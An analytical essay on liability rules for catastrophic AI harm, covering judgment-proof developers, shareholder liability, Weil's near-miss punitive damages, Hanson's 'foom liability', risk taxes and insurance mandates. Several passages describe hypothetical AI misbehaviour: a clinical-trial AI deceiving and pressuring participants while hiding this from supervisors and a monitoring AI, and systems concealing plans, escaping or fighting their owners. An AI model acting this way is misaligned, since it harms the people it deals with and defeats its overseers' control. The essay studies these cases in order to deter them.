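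Economists have compared liability rules in laboratory experiments. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) reports one in which students in Germany each received 40 units of money. In every round, a student had a 5% chance of causing an accident that wiped out another participant's money, and could pay one unit to cut that chance to 1%. Students paid 50% of the time with no liability, 66% under strict liability and 70% under negligence. The difference between the two liability rules was not statistically significant. How often students paid also did not differ significantly between victims with 30 units, whom they could repay in full, and victims with 50, whom they could not.

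The experiment didn't test the situation in which the theory predicts that insolvency matters, so its result doesn't show that insolvency is unimportant. The precaution reduced the chance of an accident by four percentage points, so a student who cared only about money should have paid for it under strict liability if they had more than 25 units to lose. Under negligence, 20 units would have been enough. The students always had at least 35, so the theory predicted the same behaviour under both rules. Victims who couldn't recover their full loss could still recover at least 70% of it, whereas the developer's victims could recover only 10% after a $1 trillion disaster.

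Without liability, the students paid to protect a stranger half the time, though someone who cared only about money would never have done so. Those who described themselves as selfish paid less often, and liability changed mainly that group's behaviour. People who run AI companies may also care about strangers, and the model leaves out this reason to take precautions. Investors and competitors may limit how far they can act on it.

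Two other experiments come closer to the problem. *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, by Jacob, Lambert and Garcia, studied pairs of firms that caused harm together and could invest in reducing it, and found that insolvency did lead to too little investment. *Laws and Norms* compared strict liability with negligence under strong enforcement and under enforcement too weak to give participants enough financial reason to avoid harming others. Both rules made people more considerate, and the results suggest that strict liability had the greater effect. That is mild evidence against Ramakrishnan's position, although students playing for a few euros are a poor guide to how a company's board would behave.

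### What a frontier developer could pay

A large developer could pay for the harm from many AI disasters. Suppose courts award $10 million for each death. An accident that killed 100 people, the ARCH Act's threshold, would cost $1 billion, which the developer in the example could pay a hundred times over. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would take all its assets. A pandemic that killed a million would cost $10 trillion, and even under strict liability the developer would pay only 1% of that. The judgment-proof problem is therefore a serious objection to relying on strict liability for the worst disasters, but not for everything the ARCH Act calls a catastrophe.

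Frontier developers differ widely in how much they could pay in damages. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories belong to groups with very profitable advertising businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend mainly on AI. Ramakrishnan notes that the leading developers and their cloud partners are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier AI. But a company that spends heavily may still be unable to pay large damages, because a data centre may belong to a landlord or serve as security for a loan, and its chips lose value quickly.

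A company's market value is also a poor guide to what victims could collect. Suppose investors value a developer at $100 billion because it has $20 billion in cash and they expect future profits worth $80 billion. After a disaster, customers would leave and governments might ban the model, so most of the $80 billion could disappear before any trial. The owners would still lose $100 billion, which is the loss that deters them, but the victims would have little more than the $20 billion in cash to share.

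If the $80 billion would disappear even without a lawsuit, liability adds less to the developer's incentives than the earlier figures suggest. In the $1 trillion example, the precaution is worth $500 million to the developer, but $400 million of that would come from protecting its future business and only $100 million from avoiding damages. Fear of losing the business may therefore do more than tort law to make such a company careful, as long as the public would learn whose model was responsible.

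Hansmann and Kraakman explain in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that when a company goes bankrupt, lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid from those assets before victims are. Victims then share what remains with the other creditors. If the developer with $20 billion in cash had pledged it against a $15 billion loan, victims could collect at most $5 billion. A company can therefore reduce what it has at stake in a lawsuit by borrowing against its assets. Some scholars would put victims ahead of lenders, which would give lenders a reason to charge dangerous companies more. But unless lenders could tell which AI developers were careful, borrowing would become more expensive for all of them.

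A bankrupt company may have little left to pay the people it harmed. The bankruptcy of the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville created a trust fund of $1.7 billion, most of the company's value, to pay people who had fallen ill. By 1991 the fund had spent it all on 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and the rest were worth an estimated $6 billion. Akey and Appel give similar examples from pollution law. The government made Superfund claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against the mining company Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of these claims.

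Hansmann and Kraakman point out that settlements can hide cases where a company does more harm than it can pay for. If a company with $3 billion does $10 billion of harm, its victims may accept $2.5 billion because a trial would be slow and risky and could never bring them more than $3 billion. The company survives and no bankruptcy appears in the statistics, but the victims have borne three-quarters of the loss. This weakens the sceptics' argument that such cases are rare and that large companies usually pay their victims.

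*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists the prospect of a government bailout among the things that limit a company's possible losses and so weaken its reasons to take care. If a government considered a frontier developer too important to lose, it might pay the victims or rescue the company, and the owners would keep part of their $100 billion. A law could reduce this danger by requiring in advance that any rescue wipe out the existing shareholders, though a later government could reverse that rule.

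### Subsidiaries and parent companies

A wealthy company can make itself judgment-proof on purpose. Suppose the developer with $100 billion moves its frontier laboratory into a subsidiary that has $5 billion, and the law treats the two as separate. The precaution against the $1 trillion disaster would then be worth $25 million to the group instead of $500 million, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

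Companies in other dangerous industries have used separate companies to limit their liability for risky work. Hansmann and Kraakman cite research on tobacco and hazardous-waste companies that openly said they had set up subsidiaries to limit their exposure to lawsuits. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes an analysis of 7,400 businesses belonging to America's 67 largest chemical groups.

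Closing a company can have a similar effect. State laws commonly let victims pursue shareholders for only three to five years after a company dissolves, and for no more than the shareholders received from it. If a small developer published a dangerous model, paid out its profits and shut down, people harmed six years later might have nobody to sue.

Shavell suggests extending liability to others who have assets of their own and can control what the company does. A parent company is the obvious candidate, but courts rarely make parents pay under ordinary corporate law. A parent can appoint a subsidiary's directors, approve its budget and supervise its finances without becoming liable for the subsidiary's actions.

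A legislature could borrow two broader tests from the Superfund cases. Courts in some regions asked whether the parent had actually controlled the subsidiary, for example by taking part in its day-to-day operations. The ARCH Act's test of day-to-day authority is similar, and a parent that stays out of the subsidiary's operations to escape it may stop asking about safety at all. Courts in other regions asked only whether the parent had the power to control the subsidiary, even if it never used that power, so a parent could not avoid liability by staying uninvolved.

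The power-to-control test suits frontier AI better, because a parent company that could have delayed a dangerous release shouldn't benefit from having ignored it. The law would need to define power. A majority of the votes clearly should count, a contractual right to block a release perhaps should, and a right to appoint one of nine directors probably should not. If the test covered every investor with some influence, investors would give up useful oversight rights to avoid liability.

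### Making shareholders pay

Hansmann and Kraakman go further and propose making all shareholders liable for the harm their company does. If a company can't pay its victims in full, each shareholder would owe a part of the shortfall proportional to their holding. In one of their examples, a hotel fire causes $200 million more damage than the company can pay. An investor who owns 5% of the hotel would owe $10 million, even if the other owners had no money. Shareholders would still have limited liability for debts to lenders and suppliers, who can protect themselves when they negotiate contracts.

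This would restore much of the incentive that the judgment-proof problem removes. After the $1 trillion disaster, the developer's shareholders would owe the remaining $900 billion. A cloud company that owned a quarter of the developer would owe $225 billion, so it would have a strong reason to ask about safety before investing. The owners would also have a reason to want the emergency shutdown system, because limiting the damage to $200 billion would reduce their bill by $800 billion.

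The proposal has to prevent shareholders from escaping liability by selling as soon as trouble appears. Hansmann and Kraakman would assign liability to whoever held shares at the earliest of three moments: when victims sued, when managers realised that lawsuits were very likely, or when the company dissolved without a successor. Later buyers would owe nothing for that disaster. For an AI company, the date could be hard to establish. If a monitoring tool reported in June that a model had escaped, but the managers understood the consequences only in July, liability for billions of dollars could depend on what they knew in between.

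The amounts would also be much larger than Hansmann and Kraakman expected. They thought it unlikely that a judgment would exceed the value of a large public company by more than about five times. An investor with $5,000 of shares in a $100,000 portfolio would owe $25,000, which they considered serious but not far outside the ordinary risks of the market. In the AI example, the shortfall is nine times the company's value, so the same investor would owe $45,000. An engineer who had received 0.01% of the developer's shares as pay, worth $10 million, would owe $90 million. The engineer would go bankrupt, and the victims would receive only part of what they were owed.

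Critics of the proposal have focused on the difficulty of collecting from shareholders. A court in one state may have no authority over shareholders in another, let alone over a foreign government's investment fund, and shares may end up with owners whom no American court can reach. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that disputes over jurisdiction would be among the most troublesome, but reply that institutions and wealthy people own most shares, so the law would work well enough if it reached the largest holders. That seems reasonable for established companies. It is less reassuring for frontier AI, where the possible damages are so large that owners would have much more reason to move their shares out of reach.

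A narrower rule would apply only to investors who own more than, say, 5% of a frontier developer. These investors are easy to identify, usually have other assets, and can demand information before they invest. The rule would spare engineers and small savers who own shares, but some investors would stay just below the threshold to avoid liability, and victims could not collect the small shareholders' part of the shortfall. New developers would also find it harder to raise money, because a large early investor would risk far more than the amount invested.

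Glynn, in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, would instead hold top corporate officers liable for their companies' torts. Officers make the decisions that shareholders can only influence, but even a very rich chief executive could pay only a tiny part of $900 billion. Liability would also give officers no more incentive to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $200 billion one if either would take everything they owned.

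## Setting damages for harms too large to pay

Nobody could pay for a $10 trillion disaster, however far the law extended liability. Weil would collect damages earlier, after near misses, which are accidents that the developer can afford to pay for but that show a risk of a far larger one. The developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the uninsurable harm it had risked, meaning harm too large for the company or any insurer to cover.

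Weil gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and the weaker AI system that monitors it. The participants fall ill and sue. Nobody wanted the system to behave this way, and the people who deployed it could not have been confident that the harm would be this small, because a system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it had the chance to do far more damage.

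### How large the award must be

Suppose the developer with $100 billion of assets releases a model with a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected uninsurable harm is $1 billion (0.01% of $10 trillion). The developer would pay almost none of that after a disaster, so the law has to collect an average of $1 billion per release from accidents. Only one release in 100 leads to an accident, so each accident has to bring in $100 billion. In general:

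punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm ÷ chance of the compensable accident

Under this rule, a precaution that halved the chance of the disaster would cut the award to $50 billion and save the developer about $500 million on average. Without punitive damages, the same precaution would save it about $5 million.

Punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe should equal the expected harm divided by the chance of the accident that led to the lawsuit, but the division is easy to forget. In Weil's illustration, 100 trial participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so Weil would give each participant $20 million in punitive damages. That amount is right only if the accident was certain to happen. If it had a 1% chance, the developer would expect to pay a total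 of $20 million for a risk with an expected harm of $2 billion, and the correct total award would be $200 billion.

The formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the right award if courts apply it literally. It multiplies the expected uninsurable harm by the plaintiffs' losses, then divides by the compensable harm the developer could have expected to cause. In the example, the losses are $100 million and the expected compensable harm is $1 million (1% of $100 million), so the award is $100 billion. But the article later suggests that courts could use the harm the system has actually done as the divisor. That harm is $100 million, so the award would be only $1 billion, a hundredth of what it should be. A statute should specify that the divisor is the compensable harm expected at release.

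### When the award exceeds the developer's assets

The $100 billion award is a thousand times the victims' compensation and would take everything the developer owns. If the risk were any larger, the developer would be judgment-proof again. If the chance of the disaster were 0.02%, for example, the award should be $200 billion, and the developer could pay only half. A precaution that cut the chance to 0.01% would save the developer almost nothing, because an accident would bankrupt it either way.

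According to Weil, the limit depends on how common near misses are. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. If there are only ten, punitive damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks. In the example, there are 100 near misses for every disaster, so damages can cover harms up to 100 times the developer's $100 billion, or $10 trillion, which puts the developer right at the limit. A company with $5 billion would reach the limit with a $500 billion disaster.

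The law also has to set a threshold above which harm counts as uninsurable. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that insurance policies currently seem to cover at most around $10 billion, although the original paper assumed a threshold of $1 trillion. Weil would start with a low threshold and let a company raise it by showing that it has bought more insurance. A developer with a $100 billion policy would pay ordinary compensation for harm up to that amount, and only risks of larger harm would count towards punitive damages.

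### Fixing the accident but not the danger

A developer could also respond by preventing small accidents without reducing the risk of a disaster. Suppose a cheap patch halves the chance of the accident to 0.5% but leaves the disaster as likely as before. The correct award doubles to $200 billion, so a developer that could pay it would still owe $1 billion on average. But this developer has only $100 billion to lose, so the patch cuts its average payment from $1 billion to $500 million. The expected harm to outsiders falls by only $500,000.

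A real fix that halved the chance of the disaster without changing the chance of the accident would also save the developer about $500 million. But if the developer has already applied the patch, the real fix would save it almost nothing, because the correct award would fall from $200 billion to $100 billion, and either amount would take everything it owns.

Companies will face this kind of choice. Weil imagines a laboratory whose tests show that a new model may be pursuing goals its makers didn't intend. The cheapest option would be to train away the one failure the testers noticed, but that would almost certainly leave the underlying problem in place. The laboratory could instead go back to an earlier version and retrain it, which would cost more, or wait for better science, which would cost the most. Weil wants liability to strengthen the position of employees who argue for caution, but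 worries that companies would fix the small failures without removing the catastrophic risk.

Weil's formula therefore gives more weight to accidents when preventing them would also make a disaster less likely. Suppose a model might deceive trial participants or might miscalculate doses, and each kind of accident has a 1% chance of happening and would do $100 million of damage. Without weighting, the punitive damages would be $50 billion for either one. Suppose also that precautions that halve the harm from deception halve the risk of disaster, while precautions that halve the harm from dosing errors cut that risk by only an eighth. The percentage cut in disaster risk divided by the percentage cut in harm, called the elasticity, is then 1 for deception and 0.25 for dosing errors. Weil multiplies each award by that accident's elasticity and divides by the average elasticity, 0.625, which gives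 $80 billion for deception and $20 billion for a dosing error. The developer would still pay $1 billion in punitive damages on average, but it would have more reason to prevent deception.

The elasticity is hard to estimate because it depends on how the developer would have prevented the accident. Thorough retraining might make the model more honest in general, while a patch might only stop it from lying to trial participants. A jury would have to decide which the developer would have chosen and how much each would have reduced the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

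### How a jury would estimate the risk

Weil proposes estimating the expected harm one scenario at a time. For each route to a catastrophe, such as helping terrorists build a biological weapon, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it, and another the chance that a capable model would do it. If the first chance is 2% and the second is 0.5%, the risk from that route is 0.01%. Adding up the expected harm from all the routes gives a minimum, because the testers won't have thought of every route. Weil suggests that groups such as METR and Apollo Research could do this work and also look for warning signs such as deception, resistance to being shut down and collusion with other AI systems.

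The estimate has to describe the risk at the time of release, as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have seen it. By the trial, the developer has probably withdrawn the model, so the remaining danger is close to zero, and the accident has shown that the model was less safe than it seemed. In the article, Weil tells evaluators not to change their probabilities because of the accident, but in the interview Weil expects jurors to learn something from it about what the developer should have known. Jurors who have just heard from the victims will find it hard to do that without also letting the accident change their estimate of the risk.

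Each side would call its own experts. If the developer's expert puts the chance of the disaster at 0.001% and the plaintiffs' expert puts it at 0.1%, the award could be between $10 billion and $1 trillion. The jury must also estimate the chance of the accident itself, and a single accident is little evidence of whether that chance was 1% or 2%. Choosing 2% instead of 1% would halve the award.

Weil replies that juries don't need to be precise. Developers respond to what they expect to pay, so random errors cancel out as long as juries don't tend to award too much or too little. But the errors stop cancelling out when some awards would exceed the developer's assets. Suppose the correct award is $100 billion, the developer has $100 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $50 billion or $150 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer expects to pay only $75 billion because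 it can't pay more than it has.

Weil points out that a jury has more evidence than a regulator because the model has already failed. But the award influences a developer's decision to release a model only if the developer can roughly predict the amount beforehand.

A statute should also state how to value lives in this calculation. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, but in almost every state, people who sue over a death can't recover the value of the victim's life to the victim. Weil points out that under a strictly literal reading, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero, since no relatives would be left to suffer a loss, though judges would probably not go that far.

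### The constitutional limits

Courts still require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, although Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky argued decades ago that these damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. Weil doesn't expect courts to drop the requirement for AI. A state legislature could, though Weil concedes that legislatures almost always restrict liability when they reform tort law.

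A statute would still have to satisfy the Due Process Clause, which limits how much a state can take from a defendant as punishment. In *BMW v. Gore*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1996) rejected a $2 million punitive award to a man who lost $4,000 when BMW sold him a repainted new car without telling him. The Court held that companies are entitled to fair notice of how severe a penalty might be. It judged the award by how reprehensible the conduct was, and by how the award compared with the harm the plaintiff suffered or might have suffered and with the civil penalties for similar conduct.

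In *State Farm Mut. Automobile Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court gave rough numbers for the second comparison. It struck down $145 million in punitive damages added to $1 million in compensation. The Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, and that when the compensation is substantial, the limit may be punitive damages equal to it. In the AI example, punitive damages of nine times the compensation would be $900 million, which would cost the developer an average of $9 million per release instead of $1 billion. Punitive damages equal to the compensation would cost it an average of $1 million per release.

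Other parts of the ruling are just as unhelpful to Weil. Utah's highest court had defended the award partly by estimating that State Farm would be punished in only one case out of 50,000, the same reasoning as dividing by the chance of the accident, but the Supreme Court still reversed the decision. The Court also treats an award as suspect when the conduct shows none of the usual signs of serious wrongdoing, such as physical harm, reckless disregard for safety or deceit. If a careful developer's model injured people, physical harm would be the only one of these signs present.

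The commentary *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)* argues that lower courts have read the ratio too rigidly and should first consider the state's purpose in allowing punitive damages. That approach would help a state that had declared its purpose was to deter uninsurable harm, but the cigarette case decided four years later creates a different obstacle.

In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. Jurors may consider the danger to others when they judge how reprehensible the conduct was, but the "potential harm" that can justify a larger award is harm to the plaintiff. Almost all of the harm from the $10 trillion disaster would have fallen on people outside the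 lawsuit.

Lawyers could try to distinguish the near-miss award by arguing that it charges the developer for taking a risk, not for injuring strangers. The Court worried that a company can't defend itself against claims by people who aren't part of the case, whereas a developer could bring experts to dispute the size of the risk. But the Court also worried that jurors would have to speculate, and they would have to speculate even more about a disaster that never happened.

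A statute could solve some of these problems. Weil thinks a law passed in advance would give companies much of the notice the Court requires. A legislature could also authorise a large civil penalty for imposing uninsurable risk, which would help with the third comparison in *BMW v. Gore*. In the State Farm opinion, as edited in Oregon State University's *Substantive Due Process*, the Court considers civil penalties alongside the ratio. Sending the money to the government might help too. In the cigarette case, Justice Stevens found the argument for counting public harm stronger when part of the award goes to the state. Weil would put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. But Stevens was in the minority, and paying the government may raise questions under the separate ban on excessive fines.

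A state law would also be limited by *BMW v. Gore*, which requires a state's penalties, including fines set by statute, to serve the state's interest in protecting its own consumers and economy. If 2% of the disaster's harm would fall on a state's residents, that state might be able to justify only $2 billion of the $100 billion. Under the same opinion, Congress can make policy for the whole country. The safest version would therefore be a federal charge for creating uninsurable risk, with the formula written into the law and the money going to the Treasury. Courts might still reject it, because none of the three rulings approves a charge a thousand times the size of the injury.

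### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a version that doesn't require a jury to estimate any probabilities. *Foom Liability* takes its name from "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that it escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson reasons that for each such disaster there would be many near misses, in which the system tries to hide its plans or break free and fails. Owners would be strictly liable for these and would have to carry insurance. The damages would be:

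D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

H is the harm to the victims, and M is a fixed sum that makes even a nearly harmless incident expensive. N is how many of eight listed factors contributed to the harm. Seven are about the system: it improved itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently. F is a number greater than 1, so each additional factor multiplies the damages.

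Hanson leaves lawmakers to choose M and F. If M is $1 million and F is 4, the damages for a $100 million accident with three of the eight items are about $6.5 billion. They rise to about $103 billion with five items, close to the award in the example, and to $6.6 trillion with all eight. Such an accident could bankrupt the developer under either proposal.

Hanson's rule gives companies clearer notice and costs them little if the dangerous behaviour never appears. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to end in human extinction, thought it might help if countries enforced it worldwide. But Weil objects that the list weighs every item equally and that many items are matters of degree, so juries would still have much discretion. For example, they would have to decide whether a model that writes some of its own training code is "self-improving". The item on negligent monitoring also brings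 fault back into a strict liability rule, and at F = 4 that finding alone would quadruple the damages.

The larger problem is that the result of Hanson's formula tracks expected harm only loosely. Two models with the same five items could differ a hundredfold in their chance of causing a disaster, yet the formula would treat them alike. A possible compromise, raised in Weil's interview, is for researchers to look for a simple rule that approximates Weil's formula and for a legislature to write that rule into law. Weil would welcome such a rule but doesn't think the science is ready.

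### A tax on the risk

The government could charge the developer $1 billion when it releases the model, instead of waiting for an accident. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, and a carbon tax is the best-known example. On average, the tax costs the developer the same as a $100 billion award after one release in 100, but the developer can easily pay it. Because the tax doesn't depend on small accidents, the developer would also have no reason to suppress them while leaving the larger risk in place.

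Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax but thinks a similar tax would suit AI poorly. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. If one has a 0.01% chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster and the other a 0.001% chance, the right taxes are $1 billion and $100 million. A tax on computing power would charge both developers the same, so it might discourage them from training large models but would give them no reason to make those models safer.

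A tax based on safety tests would avoid this, but officials would have to assess every model before anything had gone wrong. Weil argues that if they could do this well, they could simply decide which models to allow. But officials who could judge a model's risks might still know little about its benefits, as Weil partly concedes. With a $1 billion tax, a developer that expected to earn $2 billion would go ahead and one that expected to earn $500 million would not, and the government wouldn't need to know either figure.

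The tax and the punitive award both require an estimate of the expected uninsurable harm. A court estimates this harm only for models that have failed, and can use the failure as evidence, but it can collect nothing without an accident. A tax therefore suits risks that are very large compared with the accidents that reveal them, if tests can at least distinguish a $1 billion risk from a $100 million one. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* recommends using liability, regulation and risk-based taxes selectively to reduce such risks to an efficient level.

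### Disasters without near misses

If the near miss in the example were as rare as the disaster, at 0.01%, the award would have to be $10 trillion, and Weil's proposal would achieve nothing. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil, raised the possibility that very capable AI systems would either behave well or do serious harm and get away with it. Weil answered that some systems would try to take control and fail, and that others would have goals too narrow or short-term to make hiding worthwhile. Even if one system gave no warning, a slightly different one might, so a developer couldn't count on avoiding an accident. Weil acknowledges that nobody knows how often any of this would happen, and that other policies would be needed if companies could be confident that near misses were unlikely.

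Some near misses also leave nobody who can sue. If the police arrest a man just before he releases a pathogen that a model helped him make, nobody has suffered an injury. In such cases, a statute would have to let the government collect the money.

The $100 million accident would probably fall below the ARCH Act's thresholds, so its victims would have to prove negligence before they could ask for punitive damages. Adding Weil's formula to the Act without lowering the thresholds would require larger awards, because accidents large enough to qualify are rarer. If the chance of such an accident were 0.05%, the award would have to be $2 trillion, twenty times what the developer owns.

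A better trigger would depend on both the model's behavior and the damage it caused. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making developers strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or "easily could have", and suggests defining these events partly by the type of technical failure. Trout would cap the liability, arguing that raising the cap far above $200 billion would reduce releases but add little care. A drafter could adopt the trigger without the cap and list the failures that count, such as deceiving supervisors or breaking into outside systems. The 2026 break-ins would then qualify, although they did little damage.

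Frequent small incidents would also keep each award affordable. If half of all releases led to a break-in, the developer in the example would owe $2 billion for each break-in, which it could easily pay. But if the break-in did $1 million of damage, the award would be 2,000 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court rejected a ratio of 500 in *BMW v. Gore*.

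## Requiring insurance, assets or a shared fund

A developer pays punitive damages for near misses only after a model has hurt someone. If it must insure against a disaster before releasing the model, it pays part of the expected cost up front through the premium, which is lower if it can show the insurer that the model is safer.

Suppose the developer with $100 billion is about to release the model that has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and the law requires $10 billion of cover. An insurer that charged only for expected claims would set the premium at $100 million (1% of $10 billion). The precaution that halves the chance of disaster would cut the premium to $50 million. The precaution was already worth $500 million to the developer because it protected its own assets, and the $50 million saving raises that to about $550 million. For a developer with $1 billion of assets,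 the value rises from $5 million to about $55 million.

Society would gain $5 billion from the precaution, so neither developer has nearly enough incentive to take it. But the requirement multiplies the smaller developer's incentive by eleven, while raising the larger one's by only a tenth. It can also stop the smaller developer from releasing the model. Without the requirement, a smaller developer that took the precaution would expect to pay $5 million in damages. With it, the developer must also pay a $50 million premium, so it will no longer release a model that earns it $20 million.

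The effect of the requirement depends on whether a company can count its own assets towards the required sum. Shavell found that most of the statutes he examined allowed this. The $100 billion developer would then not have to buy any insurance, because it already has ten times the required sum. To raise the value of its precaution to $550 million, the law must require cover on top of assets. The developer wouldn't buy that cover voluntarily, because it would be paying for damages that it could otherwise escape through bankruptcy.

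### When insurers cannot see, price or pay

These figures assume that the insurer knows whether the developer took the precaution. If the insurer can't tell, it charges the same premium either way, and the $50 million saving disappears. Shavell points out that compulsory insurance then makes the developer slightly less careful than it would be with no insurance. A developer with $1 billion that pays a $100 million premium has only $900 million left to lose, so the precaution is worth $4.5 million to it instead of $5 million.

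Insurance can reduce care much more when the developer could have paid for the disaster itself. In the earlier example of a $20 billion disaster, an $80 million precaution saved the $100 billion developer $100 million in expected damages. If an insurer pays the first $10 billion and can't tell whether the developer took the precaution, the saving falls to $50 million and the developer skips the precaution. Economists call this moral hazard. According to Trout, Weil would limit it by having the insurer pay only after the developer's own assets run out.

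An insurer may also misjudge the risk. If it believes the chance of the $1 trillion disaster is 0.1% rather than 1%, it charges $10 million for the policy and discounts it by $5 million for the precaution. More often, insurers add a wide margin when they face an unfamiliar risk. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, gathered from conversations with insurers that they might charge 6–10% of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber policies. At 10%, the $10 billion policy would cost $1 billion, which is everything the smaller developer owns.

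Insurers also have limited capital. Trout puts the largest policies for a single company in the low billions. Some companies hold several, but Trout doubts that anyone can buy more than about $20 billion of coverage in total. US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of around $1.1 trillion, so one $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all the money they hold against unexpected claims of every kind.

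The emergency shutdown system would limit the damage to $200 billion, but an insurer would give no discount for it, because a policy capped at $20 billion would pay out in full after either a $200 billion disaster or a $1 trillion one. Private insurers can reward a developer for making a huge disaster less likely, but they have little reason to reward it for reducing the damage such a disaster would cause.

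### Requiring assets instead

A legislature could instead bar any company with less than, say, $10 billion in assets from releasing a frontier model. This would keep the smaller developer out without changing the larger one's incentives. The table shows what the precaution against the $1 trillion disaster is worth to each developer.

| Rule | Developer with $100 billion | Developer with $1 billion |
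|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $500 million | $5 million |
| $10 billion of cover, with a discount for care | about $550 million | about $55 million |
| $10 billion of cover, with no discount for care | $499.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Minimum assets of $10 billion | $500 million | may not release the model |

Shavell's comparison of insurance and asset requirements depends on whether insurers can observe how much care the insured take. If they can, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement, because it makes people more careful and lets those with little money take part in the activity if they can afford the premium. If insurers can't observe care, either requirement may do better.

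In one of Shavell's examples, people who own either 20 or 50 units of money can each cause 100 units of harm. A precaution costing 2.49 units cuts the chance of harm from 15% to 10%. This saves someone with 50 units to lose 2.5 units on average, so the precaution is just worth taking. Requiring at least 50 units in assets excludes the poorer people, and the others still take the precaution. But if the others must buy insurance that charges the same premium whether or not they take the precaution, paying it leaves them with less than 50 units and they stop taking the precaution. In another example, where precautions make no difference, requiring insurance is better because it makes people pay for the risk they create without excluding those who have little money but a good reason to take part.

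Frontier AI is somewhere between the two. Precautions matter and are hard for outsiders to assess, which favours asset requirements more than supporters of AI insurance usually admit. But Shavell notes that businesses can borrow against future profits to pay a premium. A start-up with a safe and valuable model could therefore operate under an insurance rule, whereas an asset rule would exclude it until it had raised the whole sum.

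Like strict liability, either requirement matters less when the victims are customers who understand the danger, so a mandate for AI developers should focus on harm to outsiders. The best rule also changes when the injurer controls how large the harm will be, as a developer does when deciding whether to build the shutdown system. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reworked Shavell's model for that case and found that it can be best to ban anyone who couldn't pay for the harm from taking part in the activity.

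An asset rule also has to specify which assets count. Cash is safer than chips or expected profits, but keeping it idle is expensive. Oil companies that deposit cash with a state as security for cleaning up their wells give up returns that can reach 10% a year or more. At that rate, setting aside $10 billion would cost an AI developer $1 billion a year, as much as the overpriced insurance policy.

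### Oil wells, fuel tanks and computer networks

Some industries already have such requirements, and economists have measured the effects of changing them. A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas drillers to obtain private cover for environmental damage they couldn't pay for themselves. Most did so with a bond, under which a financial company promises to pay if the driller doesn't. The price depended on the driller's finances and safety record.

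*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to compare small and large drillers before and after the change. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that small drillers broke water protection rules noticeably less often afterwards, while large drillers' violations hardly changed. This is what we would expect if the small companies had been relying on bankruptcy. Many of them cut production, and those with the worst records left the business. An earlier version of the study found that about 6% of producers left immediately, and that the smallest 80% of those that stayed produced about 5% less oil. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

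The law did not end the problem, partly because the bonds were small. They covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015, according to DeSmog's *Waves of Abandonment* (2021). The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 inactive wells had no established owner because the companies responsible were bankrupt or no longer existed.

Drillers can also sell a well before the clean-up bill arrives. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells were especially likely to be sold to low-revenue companies. The new owners got similar amounts out of the wells but were less likely to seal them. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. An AI developer could do the same with an old model whose weights are already in circulation. A statute should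 keep the original developer liable after a sale, or make the buyer hold the same cover.

The strongest evidence that insurers can prevent accidents comes from petrol stations. In the late 1980s, federal rules began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to have $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan and Illinois provided this cover through state funds, which charged every station the same whatever the condition of its tanks. By the mid-1990s both funds were insolvent. Illinois rescued its fund with a higher petrol tax, but Michigan closed its fund, so station owners there had to buy private insurance priced according to their equipment.

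Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, followed individual stations over 14 years. After Michigan's change, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to neighbouring states that kept their funds. This prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and avoided roughly $400 million in clean-up costs, at an average of $125,000 per leak. The leaks fell because insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace old steel tanks before they rusted through.

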